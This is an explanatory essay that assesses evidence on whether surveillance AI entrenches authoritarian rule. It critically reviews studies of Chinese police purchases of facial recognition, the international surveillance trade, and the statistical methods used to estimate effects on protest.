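# How much AI strengthens authoritarian control: judging it from studies of digital repression

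## The claim and the links that have to be tested

Digital repression is a state's use of digital tools to watch, censor, deter or punish its opponents. Some of these tools are crude, such as cutting off mobile internet during a demonstration. Others use surveillance AI, which is software that identifies, tracks or classifies people from cameras, phones or text. Democracies also use digital repression, though on average less than dictatorships do. Many people believe that AI makes dictatorships harder to remove, and some forecasts of lock-in, a political order that lasts for centuries or longer, depend on that belief. Researchers have tested parts of it, but most of the evidence on cause and effect comes from facial recognition that police in China bought before 2020.

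Early internet enthusiasts expected the technology to weaken state control. John Perry Barlow declared the internet a space without governments, and Nicholas Negroponte thought online censorship technically impossible. Others were pessimistic from the start, including Roger Clarke, whose term "dataveillance" meant surveillance through digital traces. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* (2026) describes both camps. In *Liberation Technology* (2010), the political scientist Larry Diamond argued that the internet and mobile phones helped citizens to mobilize, but added that autocrats were learning to master the same tools. Hope was highest soon afterwards, when social media helped protesters bring down long-ruling dictators in Egypt, Libya, Tunisia and Yemen.

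By 2020 opinion had become more pessimistic. CNAS (2020), a Washington research institute, introduced a fellow's article by saying that the vision of a more democratic future had "proved naive" and that the new technologies rivalled the methods of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. The Insider's 2026 article goes further and describes citywide video surveillance that leaves dissidents nowhere to hide. But Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, call the evidence from China ambiguous and think AI may matter more to governments that are still becoming authoritarian than to those that already are.

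### Four links

"AI entrenches autocracy" combines four claims: the state acquires an AI tool (acquisition), the tool improves what the state knows or can do (capability), that improvement reduces opposition (suppression), and the regime therefore lasts longer than it otherwise would (duration). The easiest mistake is to treat evidence for one claim as evidence for the next.

Acquisition is the easiest link to document, because many governments publish their contracts. These records show what an agency bought, but not whether anyone used it. Olvera (2024), in *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere*, cites an index in which 56 of 176 countries used AI surveillance in some capacity, and writes that the spread of AI surveillance has already given governments tools that "entrench non-democracy". The count cannot support that conclusion, because it includes democracies and would be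 the same if none of the systems worked.

Some of these systems do not work. The FSB, Russia's security service, commissioned a system to identify activists from media reports and forecast protests, but according to The Insider, the contractor never finished it. Steven Feldstein, who interviewed security officials in many countries, told Olvera that agencies often present their systems as more powerful than they are. Such systems may still suppress protest, because people who believe that cameras recognize them may stay at home even if the cameras cannot.

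A drop in protest does not show that a regime will last longer. Many protests in China concern unpaid wages, seized land or pollution, and a government can survive many of those. It can also fall to a coup, which street cameras might not detect. In *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*, an article for a general audience, Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright described digital autocracies as "far more durable". Their working paper of the same year, *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020), found a lower risk of protest where digital repression was heavier, but only a small and statistically insignificant association with longer rule. The article's claim was therefore stronger than the paper's results. *Information Control in Autocracies* (Talgatova, 2026), a review of the research, concludes that the field still has no definitive understanding of the long-term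 effects on regime stability.

### The ruler's information problem

The main theoretical reason to expect surveillance to help a dictator is that frightened people hide what they think. In late 1989 the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceauşescu addressed a crowd in Bucharest that his own party had assembled. He seems to have expected support, but the crowd jeered him, and within four days he was dead. The economist Ronald Wintrobe later called this predicament the "dictator's dilemma": the more people fear a ruler, the less he learns about their real opinions, and the more reason he has to feel insecure.

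Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, turned the idea into a formal model. Let *p* be the chance, before anyone has seen any evidence, that the ruler is popular. A popular ruler always receives public signs of support. An unpopular one receives them anyway with probability *q*, and *q* rises with repression, because more people pretend. After a show of support, the chance that he really is popular is

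p / (p + (1 − p) × q).

Suppose *p* is 0.4. Applause raises the estimate to 0.87 in a mild regime where *q* is 0.1, but only to 0.43 in a harsh one where *q* is 0.9. The harsh regime's ruler therefore gets almost no information from applause, and must either call out his security forces, perhaps unnecessarily, or do nothing and risk losing power.

Repression also has a direct benefit in the model, since a ruler who already has a large security apparatus on the payroll can mobilize it inexpensively. The most repressive rulers therefore mobilize routinely and survive. Moderately repressive rulers who were unlikely to be popular are in more danger, because they gamble that their public support is sincere while the opposition gambles that it is not. Better information would therefore help rulers in that middle range most. It would do more to spare the most repressive rulers the expense of unnecessary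 crackdowns than to keep them in power.

A ruler may also not know which people oppose him. Xu, in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020), calls this the vertical information problem. The horizontal problem is that citizens do not know how many of their neighbours share their discontent. A government that cannot identify its most determined opponents has to rely on co-optation, which means winning acquiescence with benefits such as welfare and public services, and it has to offer them to nearly everyone. Surveillance that identifies those opponents makes targeted repression, meaning action against identified individuals, cheaper than co-optation.

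Facial recognition mainly helps a government identify who opposes it. It might have helped Ceauşescu identify the people who jeered him, but not predict that they would. Software that reads what people write could in principle gauge the general mood, but people may hide their views there too. Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that people under repression also guard what they say in the data from which an AI system learns, so more repression leaves it less to learn from. Xu similarly concedes that preventive arrests may teach people to hide their views better, which he thinks gives governments a reason to keep many of those arrests quiet.

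### AI and the older digital tools

Much of what people describe as AI repression needs no AI. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, define AI systems as machine-based systems that generate predictions, recommendations or decisions, and they count internet shutdowns and social media bans as non-AI tools. China's Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance programme that began around the turn of the century, shows how much a state can do without AI. Its first phase, which ended in 2005, consisted mostly of population databases, identity-card scanners in places such as hotels and railway stations, and software that searched websites for keywords. With only a list and a network connection, the system could alert local police when a blacklisted petitioner bought a train ticket to Beijing, and they could send officers to stop the journey. Street cameras came in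 the next phase and facial recognition later still, so findings about the first phase are evidence about the effects of databases, not AI.

Keyword filters censor messages by comparing them with a list of forbidden terms. Chinese internet users got round a ban on *hexie*, "harmonization", a euphemism for censorship, by writing the characters for "river crab", which sound almost the same. The filter missed the substitute, so a human censor had to catch it. The Insider reports that neural networks that take account of context can now do most of that work. Carrozza and colleagues see AI as adding speed, scale and adaptability to the existing tools, while Sania and colleagues stress the labour it saves.

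Studies that compare countries seldom separate AI from other tools of digital repression. Frantz and colleagues define digital repression to include internet shutdowns and disinformation campaigns as well as AI surveillance, so their results cannot isolate what AI contributes. Counting cameras does not isolate AI either, since only about 7% of Russia's 15 million video cameras were connected to it in May 2026.

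### Why plain comparisons mislead

Governments buy surveillance where they expect unrest. Suppose the police in a city with 40 protests a year buy facial recognition, and the number falls to 30. Another city has 10 protests a year, and its police don't buy the technology. Someone who compares the two cities afterwards will see three times as many protests in the one with facial recognition, and may conclude that the technology is useless or even provokes people, although it may have prevented 10 protests a year.

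The opposite error is to credit the technology with calm that it did not produce. Police may buy equipment just after unrest peaks, when it would tend to subside anyway. A rich city may be able to afford both cameras and the public services that keep people content.

Real figures can be misread in the same ways. Carrozza and colleagues point out that the China Dissent Monitor, which counts protests, has recorded more and more of them as digital control has deepened. This is good evidence that surveillance has not ended protest, but poor evidence that it has not reduced it, because, as they acknowledge, there might otherwise have been more. Comparisons between countries are also hard to interpret. Olvera notes that states whose democratic institutions have eroded import more surveillance AI, but that we can't tell from the statistics alone whether the purchases sped up the erosion or followed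 from it.

Researchers can get closer to cause and effect in several ways. One is to use *fixed effects*, which give each place and each period its own baseline. This removes the influence of lasting differences between places and of shocks that hit the whole country at once. The restless city then counts as unusually restless only when it has more protests than usual for that city. Fixed effects do not remove the influence of a change that hits one place at one time, such as the closure of a city's largest factory.

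*Difference-in-differences* compares the change over time in places that got a technology with the change in places that did not. Xu uses this design to compare Chinese counties with and without completed Golden Shield systems. Suppose protests fell from 40 to 30 in the restless city, which got the technology, and from 10 to 8 in the quiet one, which did not. The estimated effect is a drop of 8. This assumes that protests in both cities would otherwise have changed by the same amount. If they would instead have changed by the same percentage, most of the effect disappears, because protests fell by 25% in the restless city and 20% in the quiet one.

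An *instrumental variable* is an outside source of variation that moves the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of police purchases in China, uses local weather as an instrument to test whether unrest leads the police to buy facial recognition. Weather affects whether unrest breaks out on a given day. The weak point is the assumption that weather affects purchases only through unrest. A storm that ruined local businesses would also cut the tax revenue that pays for the police, so the authors check that their result holds when they account for local income and revenue.

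A *placebo test* checks that an effect is absent where the proposed cause could not produce it. If AI bought by hospitals and schools appeared to reduce protest as much as AI bought by the police, something other than AI, perhaps a competent local government, would probably be reducing protest.

The *standard deviation* measures how widely a quantity varies, and several studies state their effects in it. In the data of Beraja and colleagues, the average prefecture (the Chinese administrative level between province and county) had 2.4 events of unrest per quarter, with a standard deviation of 18.5. "One standard deviation more unrest" means about 18 extra events, more than seven times the average, because a few places and periods had far more unrest than the rest. A result is *statistically significant* if chance alone would rarely produce one so large when there is no real effect, usually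 less than 5% of the time. The link between digital repression and longer rule in the working paper by Frantz and colleagues is not statistically significant. Their data cover a fairly short run of years and can't rule out an effect of zero, but they don't show that the effect is zero either.

None of these methods can correct a bad count of protests, and in a censored country the counts come from news reports or social media. Beraja and colleagues take theirs from GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news articles around the world. Their data include 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020. Only about a quarter were protests, and the rest were demands and threats, such as a threat to boycott.

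Censorship distorts protest counts most if it changes along with the technology. A city that buys facial recognition might also censor local news more heavily, and protests would then disappear from the data while continuing in the street. Beraja and colleagues reply that the Chinese authorities have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, that counts from Radio Free Asia reach similar levels, and that more and less sensitive kinds of event show the same patterns. This defence is fair but incomplete, because Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found, in work that Talgatova's review treats as a reference point, that Chinese censors give priority to posts connected with collective action. Protest counts from Chinese social media include only the posts those censors left up, so a lower count may mean fewer protests or faster deletion.

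## Whether governments buy surveillance AI because of unrest

Police in China bought more facial recognition in the months after local unrest. The main evidence comes from Beraja and colleagues, who compared their counts of unrest with the procurement contracts that government agencies publish.

The researchers started with 2,997,105 contracts that Chinese government bodies signed between 2013 and 2019, taken from a Ministry of Finance database. To find the AI purchases, they listed 7,837 Chinese firms that produce facial recognition and looked for contracts those firms had won. Some of the firms, such as Yitu, specialize in facial recognition. Others are hardware makers with a large software business, such as Hikvision, or AI units inside conglomerates such as Baidu.

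The firms had won 28,023 public security contracts, defined as contracts with police departments, border and national security agencies, and other offices responsible for domestic order, plus all contracts for three national surveillance projects. In August 2018, for example, a municipal police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a facial recognition system that would cover at least 30 million people. The main analysis compares prefectures, so it leaves out purchases by the central and provincial governments. This removes almost 40% of the public security contracts in Xinjiang, the region known for the heaviest surveillance.

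### The size of the effect

The authors estimate this equation:

AI(i, t+1) = β × Unrest(i, t) + α(t) + γ(i) + δ(t) × X(i) + ε(i, t)

The subscript *i* is a prefecture and *t* is a quarter of a year. AI(i, t+1) is the number of public security contracts with facial recognition firms in the following quarter. The contracts are counted a quarter later because an agency needs time to draw up and award them. Unrest(i, t) is the number of unrest events in the current quarter. γ(i) and α(t) are the fixed effects for prefectures and quarters. X(i) is a set of local characteristics such as income, population and government revenue, and δ(t) lets their influence change from quarter to quarter. ε(i, t) is the error term, which captures the variation the other terms don't explain. The coefficient of interest, β, measures the extra purchases that follow extra unrest.

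A one-standard-deviation increase in unrest is associated with an increase of about 0.20 standard deviations in purchases of surveillance AI. This estimate, β, stays between 0.196 and 0.205 whichever characteristics the regression includes, and results are similar for protests, demands and threats separately. The timing also supports the view that police buy in response to unrest. Purchases were only slightly higher in the quarters before an episode, rose sharply in the quarter after it and then fell back. If police had been buying in anticipation of unrest, or if booming cities simply had more unrest and more purchases, more of the rise should have come earlier.

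In the paper's summary table, the standard deviation is 18.5 for events of unrest and about 3.5 for contracts. So 18.5 additional events in one quarter led to about 0.7 more contracts in the next, or one for every 27 events. The average prefecture signed 1.7 such contracts a quarter.

At this rate, episodes of unrest would account for only about 5% of purchases. The average prefecture had 2.4 events a quarter, which would explain 0.09 of the 1.7 contracts it signed. The political share may be larger, because this estimate leaves out purchases that police made from a general fear of unrest rather than after an episode. The estimate is also rough because the paper's event counts don't match. An average of 2.4 events across the 8,167 prefecture-quarters in the table comes to about 19,800 events, roughly twice the 9,267 reported elsewhere in the paper.

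National programmes probably explain many of the other purchases. The online magazine ChinaFile examined some 76,000 procurement notices for surveillance goods and services, dating from 2004 to May 2020. Its *Key Takeaways* reports that the annual number of notices grew by nearly 1,900% between 2010 and 2019, and that authorities in at least 998 counties, a third of all counties in China, bought surveillance equipment in 2019 alone. Local unrest is unlikely to explain so much growth in so many places at once, and central money and targets are a more obvious cause. ChinaFile's *Budgeting for Surveillance* cites a central government plan under which 250 model cities would allocate 10 billion renminbi to Sharp Eyes, a video surveillance programme, between 2016 and 2020. The fixed effects for each quarter remove the increase in buying common to all prefectures, so β measures only the additional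 buying by a prefecture after an unusually restless quarter.

Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. An additional 18.5 events were followed by the purchase of about 5,400 additional cameras, an increase of 0.42 to 0.44 standard deviations. The average prefecture bought about 2,100 a quarter. A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols. Beraja and colleagues argue that this shows the AI contracts were not "window dressing". That seems right, since a department that only wanted to impress its superiors would have little reason to rearrange its staff. But cameras and desk officers are also useful against burglary, so these changes don't show that police used the technology against protesters.

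### The weather instrument

Some other change in a prefecture might have raised both unrest and purchases. For example, a new party secretary might provoke protests by seizing land for development and also be keen on new technology. Fixed effects would not remove the secretary's influence, so the study uses weather data.

They take 18 daily weather measures, including rainfall, thunder, wind and visibility, and assign each of 344 prefectures to its nearest weather station. They then combine these measures with one another and with an indicator of whether unrest broke out in at least one other prefecture on the same day. They include the indicator because on many days nobody in China plans to protest, so the weather cannot encourage or discourage anyone. When people are protesting in several cities, a thunderstorm may determine whether people in another city protest too.

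This produces a very large number of possible predictors. The authors use LASSO, a type of regression that discards predictors that add little, so that they don't have to choose among them by hand. They add up the predicted unrest over each quarter and find that it leads to more purchases in the next. β rises to between 0.35 and 0.38, or 1.2 or 1.3 additional contracts for 18.5 additional events.

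The instrument depends on more than weather. LASSO gives the most weight to thunder on days with unrest elsewhere. Weather alone doesn't strongly predict local unrest, and when the authors tried to predict purchases from weather alone, LASSO selected no variables. They find the second result reassuring, and in one respect it is, because weather alone should have predicted purchases if storms affected them directly.

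However, the instrument also depends on unrest elsewhere, which may itself affect purchases. Suppose that during a national wave of protest Beijing pressed southern cities to buy surveillance technology, and that these cities also have more thunderstorms. The instrument would then predict purchases even if local unrest had no effect on them. Fixed effects would not solve this, and controls for income, population and revenue would help only if the cities under pressure differed from the others in those ways. There is no particular evidence that this happened, but the weather result is weaker support than a purely random instrument would provide.

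The estimate also depends on how the data are randomly divided. The method chooses predictors in some parts of the data and applies them to the others, and a number called the seed determines the division. The main results use seed 1. When the authors repeated the analysis with the first 100 seeds, the median estimate was 0.241, well below the published figures of 0.35 to 0.38.

That makes the gap between the two methods less puzzling. The paper suggests that the ordinary estimate may be too low because news-based counts of unrest contain errors, or that weather matters most in places that own little AI and so buy more of it after unrest. Either could be true, but the difference between 0.20 and 0.24 is small. Alternative instruments and estimation methods, including one that uses only rain, thunder and wind, give results between 0.20 and 0.40. The most reasonable reading is an effect of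 0.20 to 0.25, or roughly one additional contract for every 22 to 27 events.

### Rothschild's data and the limits of procurement records

The political scientist Viola Rothschild (2024) reached a similar conclusion from separate data. She matched local purchases of digital surveillance technology in China with protests that a deep-learning system had identified from text and images on social media. Local authorities spent more on digital surveillance in response to high volumes of protest. More violent protests led to significantly higher spending, but what the protesters demanded made no significant difference.

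The agreement between the two studies is valuable because one counts protests from news reports and the other from social media, so the same distortion from censorship is unlikely to explain both results. The purchases in Rothschild's data cover digital surveillance in general, though, and are not specifically evidence about AI.

Her finding about violence also complicates the political interpretation. Local officials seem to have responded to disorder. If they had bought surveillance mainly to suppress opposition to the party, they would probably have responded more to some demands than to others. They may regard any violent crowd as a political threat, but officials concerned only with public safety might have bought the same equipment.

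Rothschild objects to the way *AI-tocracy* classifies contracts. Its public security category includes all contracts with local police departments and various urban management offices, and she points out that many of these contracts, perhaps most, are for things unrelated to surveillance, such as office supplies, assistants and building repairs. But Beraja and colleagues count only contracts that went to firms on their list of facial recognition companies, which would exclude a stationery supplier, so the problem is less serious than it would be if they counted every police contract.

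The objection is still partly right, because the list identifies the seller but not the product. Hikvision also sells ordinary cameras, so a police contract with Hikvision might count as AI even if it paid for plain cameras or their maintenance. Some of the increase in purchases after unrest may therefore be conventional equipment.

A contract also doesn't always make clear whom the agency wants to watch, since a "smart platform" in a procurement record could be meant for citizens, for the government's own front-line staff or for both. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes work by Han Zhang, a sociologist at Brown University, on 51,611 Chinese procurement contracts. Zhang separates surveillance of citizens from surveillance of front-line staff. These staff include grid workers, who monitor the households in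 a small area and mediate disputes. They must now carry smartphones that track their movements, and upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. Cities have a motive for this besides unrest, because grid workers tend to shirk tedious or risky work. Zhang also finds fewer protests in cities that monitor grid workers this way.

The records are also probably incomplete, according to ChinaFile, partly because the party-state tends to withhold information. ChinaFile relied on procurement notices because its reporters could not work on the ground in China. The true response to unrest is larger than 0.20 if agencies hide more contracts after unrest, and smaller if they publicize more purchases then to deter protesters or reassure superiors. Rothschild notes that Chinese officials have made little effort to hide the expansion of surveillance and that state media often celebrate it, so wholesale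 concealment seems unlikely.

Even a complete set of contracts wouldn't show whether the equipment works. ChinaFile describes the coordination of China's cameras and other surveillance tools as "partial at best" and their efficacy as uncertain. Researchers can check some purchases by looking for the equipment. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images from 577,637 locations in China. It still had to use procurement records for facial recognition, since a photograph of a camera doesn't show what software analyses the video.

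### Buying from abroad

Governments that cannot produce surveillance AI can import it. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), Beraja, Kao and colleagues identified 1,636 deals between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries from 2008 to 2021. They compiled the deals from the sources behind a 2019 report by the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, and from company websites and news coverage. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, or about 15% of the total, followed by the United States with 215.

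Chinese exports went to undemocratic countries more often than American exports did. In an earlier version of the study (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), 44% of Chinese exports went to autocracies and weak democracies, compared with 24% of American exports. The averages per country for the 100 largest economies were as follows:

| Surveillance AI deals per importing country, 2008–2021 | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
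|---|---|---|
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

The first group had 48 countries and the second had 52, so these averages imply that about 60% of China's deals, not 44%, were with the second group. The size of the tilt is therefore less clear than its direction.

Strong democracies imported more than twice as much in total, partly because they are richer. The paper adjusts for this by controlling for national income and comparing surveillance AI with other advanced technologies, such as robotics and genomics. At a given level of income and distance, autocracies and weak democracies were 3.8 percentage points less likely than strong democracies to import another advanced technology from a given exporter. For surveillance AI, the gap was only about 0.5 points. So when the paper describes these countries as "more likely to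 import surveillance AI", it means that they were about as likely to import it as comparable strong democracies, despite being less likely to import the other technologies.

China's own exports lean more strongly towards less democratic countries. China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a strong democracy, but showed no such preference when selling other advanced technology. American exports of surveillance AI did not lean significantly either way. Three of the 23 American companies in the data had adopted policies against some of these sales, which might have pushed buyers towards China. But the first such policy dates from 2018, and China's exports already leaned towards less democratic countries before then, though somewhat less strongly. Chinese aid doesn't explain the pattern either. Chinese products may be cheaper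 or better suited to political control, or Beijing may subsidize the sales, but the data cannot separate these explanations.

Democratic buyers also have their own reasons to choose Chinese suppliers. *China's Expansion into Brazilian Digital Surveillance Markets*, by Majerowicz and De Carvalho, examines Brazil under President Jair Bolsonaro, who was openly hostile to China. Throughout his presidency, state and city governments bought Chinese surveillance technology, whether allied with him or with the opposition. It is hard to explain such purchases as attempts to copy Chinese politics.

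The trade study depends mostly on what companies announce. Firms do publicize some sales to governments with poor reputations, and the study found press releases for an American deal with Kuwait and a Chinese one with Saudi Arabia. But *How Civil Society Exposes the Human Rights Risks*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes many surveillance deals as opaque and credits local civil society organizations with most of what outsiders know about them. Secret deals are probably more common where the press is weak, in which case the table understates imports by autocracies.

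### Imports in years of unrest

Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years when they had more unrest. An increase of one standard deviation in unrest raised the likelihood by 7 percentage points, or by 9 to 10 after accounting for each country's own trend. The first figure falls just short of conventional statistical significance, and the others barely reach it. The likelihood did not rise in the two years before the unrest or the two years after it. The pattern did not appear in strong democracies, in imports from the United States, or in imports of other advanced technology from China.

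This resembles the result for Chinese prefectures, but the evidence is weaker. The data are yearly, so we can't tell whether a government signed a deal before or after the unrest began. The definition of unrest is also much broader. In China, Beraja and colleagues counted protests, demands and threats. The trade study counts 12 categories of event, including coercion, investigations and violence. One of its sample headlines is about police in Laos arresting eight activists before they could hold a protest. Some of what the study counts as unrest is therefore repression. A government that arrests its opponents and buys facial recognition in the same year may be carrying out a single plan rather than reacting to unrest. Imports of Chinese weapons rose in the same years, which fits either explanation.

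Countries that imported more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest also had a larger decline in the quality of their elections, as measured by an index that includes whether the opposition may run and whether the media are biased. This is a correlation across only 46 countries, and Beraja and colleagues don't claim that the technology caused the decline. They suggest that the imports and the decline may both result from a government's decision to tighten its control. The correlation is similar, though less precise, for surveillance AI from the United States. This supports their explanation, since it suggests that the buyer's intentions matter more than where the software comes from.

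They make a similar comparison for changes of regime. Of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that imported an above-median amount of Chinese surveillance AI during high unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. With so few cases, chance alone would produce a difference this large nearly a fifth of the time. Governments determined to stay in power may also have bought the most.

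### What police contracts do for the industry

The second half of *AI-tocracy* examines whether police demand helps the companies that supply the police. Beraja and colleagues call a contract "politically motivated" if a public security agency signed it in a prefecture that had above-median unrest in the previous quarter. They infer the motive from timing, since the contracts don't state one. They then count the software products that each company registers with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology before and after its first such contract. Chinese companies must register new releases and major upgrades.

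Two years after the contract, companies had produced about 10 more products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About five of these were for commercial customers and three or four for government, but this split is approximate because the neural network that sorted products by customer was right only 72% of the time. Before winning a contract, these companies had not been growing faster than others. The result also holds for new products and full new versions alone, so minor updates don't explain it.

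Any government contract might help a company by providing money and connections, so the authors compare police contracts with those from public banks, hospitals and schools in prefectures with similar levels of unrest. Companies with police contracts produced almost 10 more products over two years. After the authors adjust for company size and contract value, the difference falls to four and is no longer statistically significant. They consider this adjustment too strict, because larger contracts may be one way police demand helps. Even so, the result leaves open how much of the benefit comes from the size of police contracts and how much from something specific to police work.

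Data is probably what makes this case unusual. A company that works for the police may gain access to huge amounts of street video and official records, which it can also use to train software for shops and offices. Companies with police contracts also produced more software for storing and managing data, which supports this explanation. Other companies did not seem to lose out, as the study found no drop in output among firms without contracts in the same places or corporate groups.

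Unrest itself may matter less to the industry than the term "politically motivated" suggests. Companies' commercial output rose at least as much after police contracts from prefectures with unrest as after those from calm ones, but the difference was not noticeable for most of the period. A police department that buys facial recognition to catch thieves may therefore help its supplier almost as much as one that buys it for fear of a riot.

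Police contracts also made companies more likely to begin exporting. Companies whose first contract came from the police in a restless prefecture were 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start selling abroad than those whose first contract came from another public body there, which the paper describes as a tripling. Still, only 1% of the companies that won a politically motivated police contract exported anything between 2014 and 2021.

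## Whether the purchases reduce protest

*AI-tocracy*, by Beraja and colleagues, found that Chinese prefectures whose police had bought more facial recognition had smaller surges of unrest when the weather favoured protest. This is the main evidence that surveillance AI reduces protest, but smaller surges during favourable weather don't necessarily mean less unrest overall.

The study could not simply compare protest before and after a purchase. Police buy the technology after unrest, and unrest tends to persist, so the technology could seem to have failed even if it worked. In these data, a prefecture with one standard deviation more unrest in one quarter typically has about 0.30 standard deviations more in the next.

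Beraja and colleagues instead examine how weather affects unrest in different prefectures. Suppose people are protesting in several parts of China, and two cities have the same weather, which suits a protest. If facial recognition works, the city whose police already have more of it should see less unrest. They measure how favourable the weather is using the unrest that LASSO predicted in the procurement analysis.

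### The second equation

The authors estimate:

Unrest(i, t) = β1 × AIstock(i, t−1) + β2 × Weather(i, t) + β3 × Weather(i, t) × AIstock(i, t−1) + α(t) + γ(i) + δ(t) × X(i) + ε(i, t)

AIstock(i, t−1) is the number of public security AI contracts that prefecture *i* had accumulated by the previous quarter. Weather(i, t) is the predicted unrest. Both are in standard deviations from their averages, so zero means the average. The last four terms are the same fixed effects, local characteristics and error term as before.

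β2 is 0.918. In a prefecture with an average stock of AI, weather that is one standard deviation more favourable therefore brings 0.918 standard deviations more unrest, or about 17 events in a quarter. β3 is −0.2265, which is the amount that each additional standard deviation of AI takes off the weather effect. With one standard deviation more AI than average, the effect is 0.918 − 0.2265, or about 0.69, which is 13 events. With two, it is about 0.46, or nearly 9 events. Each standard deviation of AI thus removes about a quarter of the original weather effect.

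β3 has a standard error of 0.1153, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.45 to almost zero, so one standard deviation more AI might halve the weather effect or leave it unchanged. The baseline estimate is significant at the 10% level and narrowly misses the 5% level. It is significant at the 5% level after adjusting for population, either alone or together with income and government revenue, and the reduction is then 28% or 29%. The true uncertainty may be somewhat greater, because the weather measure is itself a prediction. The published standard errors account for the similarity between quarters in the same prefecture, but apparently not for errors in that prediction.

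### What happens to total unrest

AI reduces the effect of weather on protest by a quarter, but this does not mean a quarter less protest. The effect of AI on protest in average weather, β1, is only −0.008 standard deviations, or 0.15 fewer events per calendar quarter, about 6% of the average of 2.4. With all the controls, it shrinks to −0.002, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Because the weather measure averages zero, β1 also estimates the average effect across all quarters, in good weather and bad.

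The two results are consistent because the effect of AI in the equation changes linearly with the weather. One standard deviation more AI reduces unrest by about four events when the weather is one standard deviation more favourable than average, and the equation implies that it increases unrest by about four events when the weather is one standard deviation less favourable.

Surveillance is unlikely to cause protests in bad weather, and Beraja and colleagues point out that this increase is not statistically significant. They think AI makes little difference when unrest is unlikely and reduces unrest when conditions favour it, which would reduce the total. That is plausible, and β1 may understate the reduction because police buy AI in places where unrest is already rising. Still, the study does not cleanly estimate the change in total unrest. The abstract's claim that AI procurement "suppresses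 subsequent unrest" is stronger than the equation supports. *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, a summary from MIT, where Beraja teaches, goes further and describes the technology as quelling dissent, which includes much besides street protest.

The graph that accompanies the result may also exaggerate the contrast. It compares prefectures two standard deviations above the average AI stock with prefectures two below it. Purchases vary so much between prefectures that the line for low AI probably represents a negative number of contracts, which no police force can have.

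### Cameras and placebo tests

The authors repeat the analysis with other things a prefecture might have accumulated. These are the baseline results:

| Measure, one standard deviation higher | Change in the weather effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| AI bought by public security agencies | −0.227 | 0.115 |
| Public security AI multiplied by surveillance cameras | −0.569 | 0.228 |
| AI bought by other public bodies | −0.044 | 0.030 |
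| Unrest in the previous quarter | −0.011 | 0.019 |

In the placebo test, AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools reduces the weather effect by only about 5%, and even that could be chance. But the difference between the police and placebo results is 0.18, with a standard error of 0.12 if the two estimates are treated as independent, which is only roughly right. That difference isn't statistically significant, so the placebo test supports the paper's explanation but doesn't settle whether it is correct.

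Another possibility is that police who have just faced unrest buy AI and also crack down in other ways, and that the crackdown might be what prevents the next surge. If so, recent unrest should itself weaken the weather effect, and it does not. Ambitious city leaders might also buy AI and suppress protest by other means, so the authors built an index of each leader's chances of promotion from age, tenure and rank. The weather effect showed no clear relationship to the index. Adjusting for police hiring left the AI result almost unchanged.

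Cameras alone had no detectable effect on unrest. Cameras combined with AI halved the weather effect, according to the paper, though its baseline figures imply a reduction of about 62%. This makes practical sense, since video from thousands of cameras is of limited use if officers have to watch it all, and facial recognition needs good video to be useful.

But the test doesn't isolate the benefit of combining AI with cameras. The equation replaces the AI stock with the product of AI and cameras, whereas such an equation would normally include AI, cameras and their product as separate terms. A prefecture with a lot of AI will usually have a high product too, so the larger effect may partly repeat the result for AI alone.

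In the joint estimate, one standard deviation more of the combined stock is associated with 0.246 standard deviations more unrest in average weather, or between four and five more events a quarter. The combination is associated with less unrest only when the weather is at least 0.43 standard deviations more favourable than average. This is probably because police bought both technologies where they expected trouble.

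### Other differences between prefectures

Prefectures did not acquire facial recognition at random. The weather is close to random, but it might affect protest less in places with more AI for reasons unrelated to AI. People in large, rich cities might plan protests well in advance and go ahead in the rain, while villagers might gather only when the weather is good. The study's controls would not remove this difference, because they let income and population affect how much unrest a prefecture has, but not how strongly its people respond to the weather.

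The timing of the purchases creates a similar problem. A prefecture's stock of contracts can only grow, so most observations with a lot of AI come from the later years. If weather affected protest less in 2019 than in 2014, perhaps because repression had tightened nationally, the estimated effect of AI would include that change. The placebo test helps with both problems. Hospitals and schools also bought more AI every year, and probably bought more in rich cities, yet their purchases barely changed the effect of weather on protest.

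Looking at hospitals' AI purchases helps less in ruling out the effects of other equipment that police and neighbourhood officials buy at the same time. Han Zhang argues, according to the Population Studies and Training Center, that tracking grid workers can reduce protest even without surveillance of citizens. If cities that buy facial recognition also start to track their grid workers, protest may fall partly because those workers now do their rounds. Hospitals' purchases would not reveal this. Some of the contracts in *AI-tocracy* may pay for such tracking.

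A better test would use differences in AI adoption that did not result from local unrest. Research on crime comes closer. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping an Eye on the Villain*, studied Chinese surveillance cameras between 2014 and 2019, using the number of camera producers a city already had as an instrument for how many cameras it installed. Crime fell faster in cities with denser camera networks, especially crime that is visible in public. The instrument is imperfect because cities that make electronics may differ from others in ways that affect crime, but the number of existing producers is at least not a response to recent crime. *AI-tocracy* has no such instrument for its stock of facial recognition.

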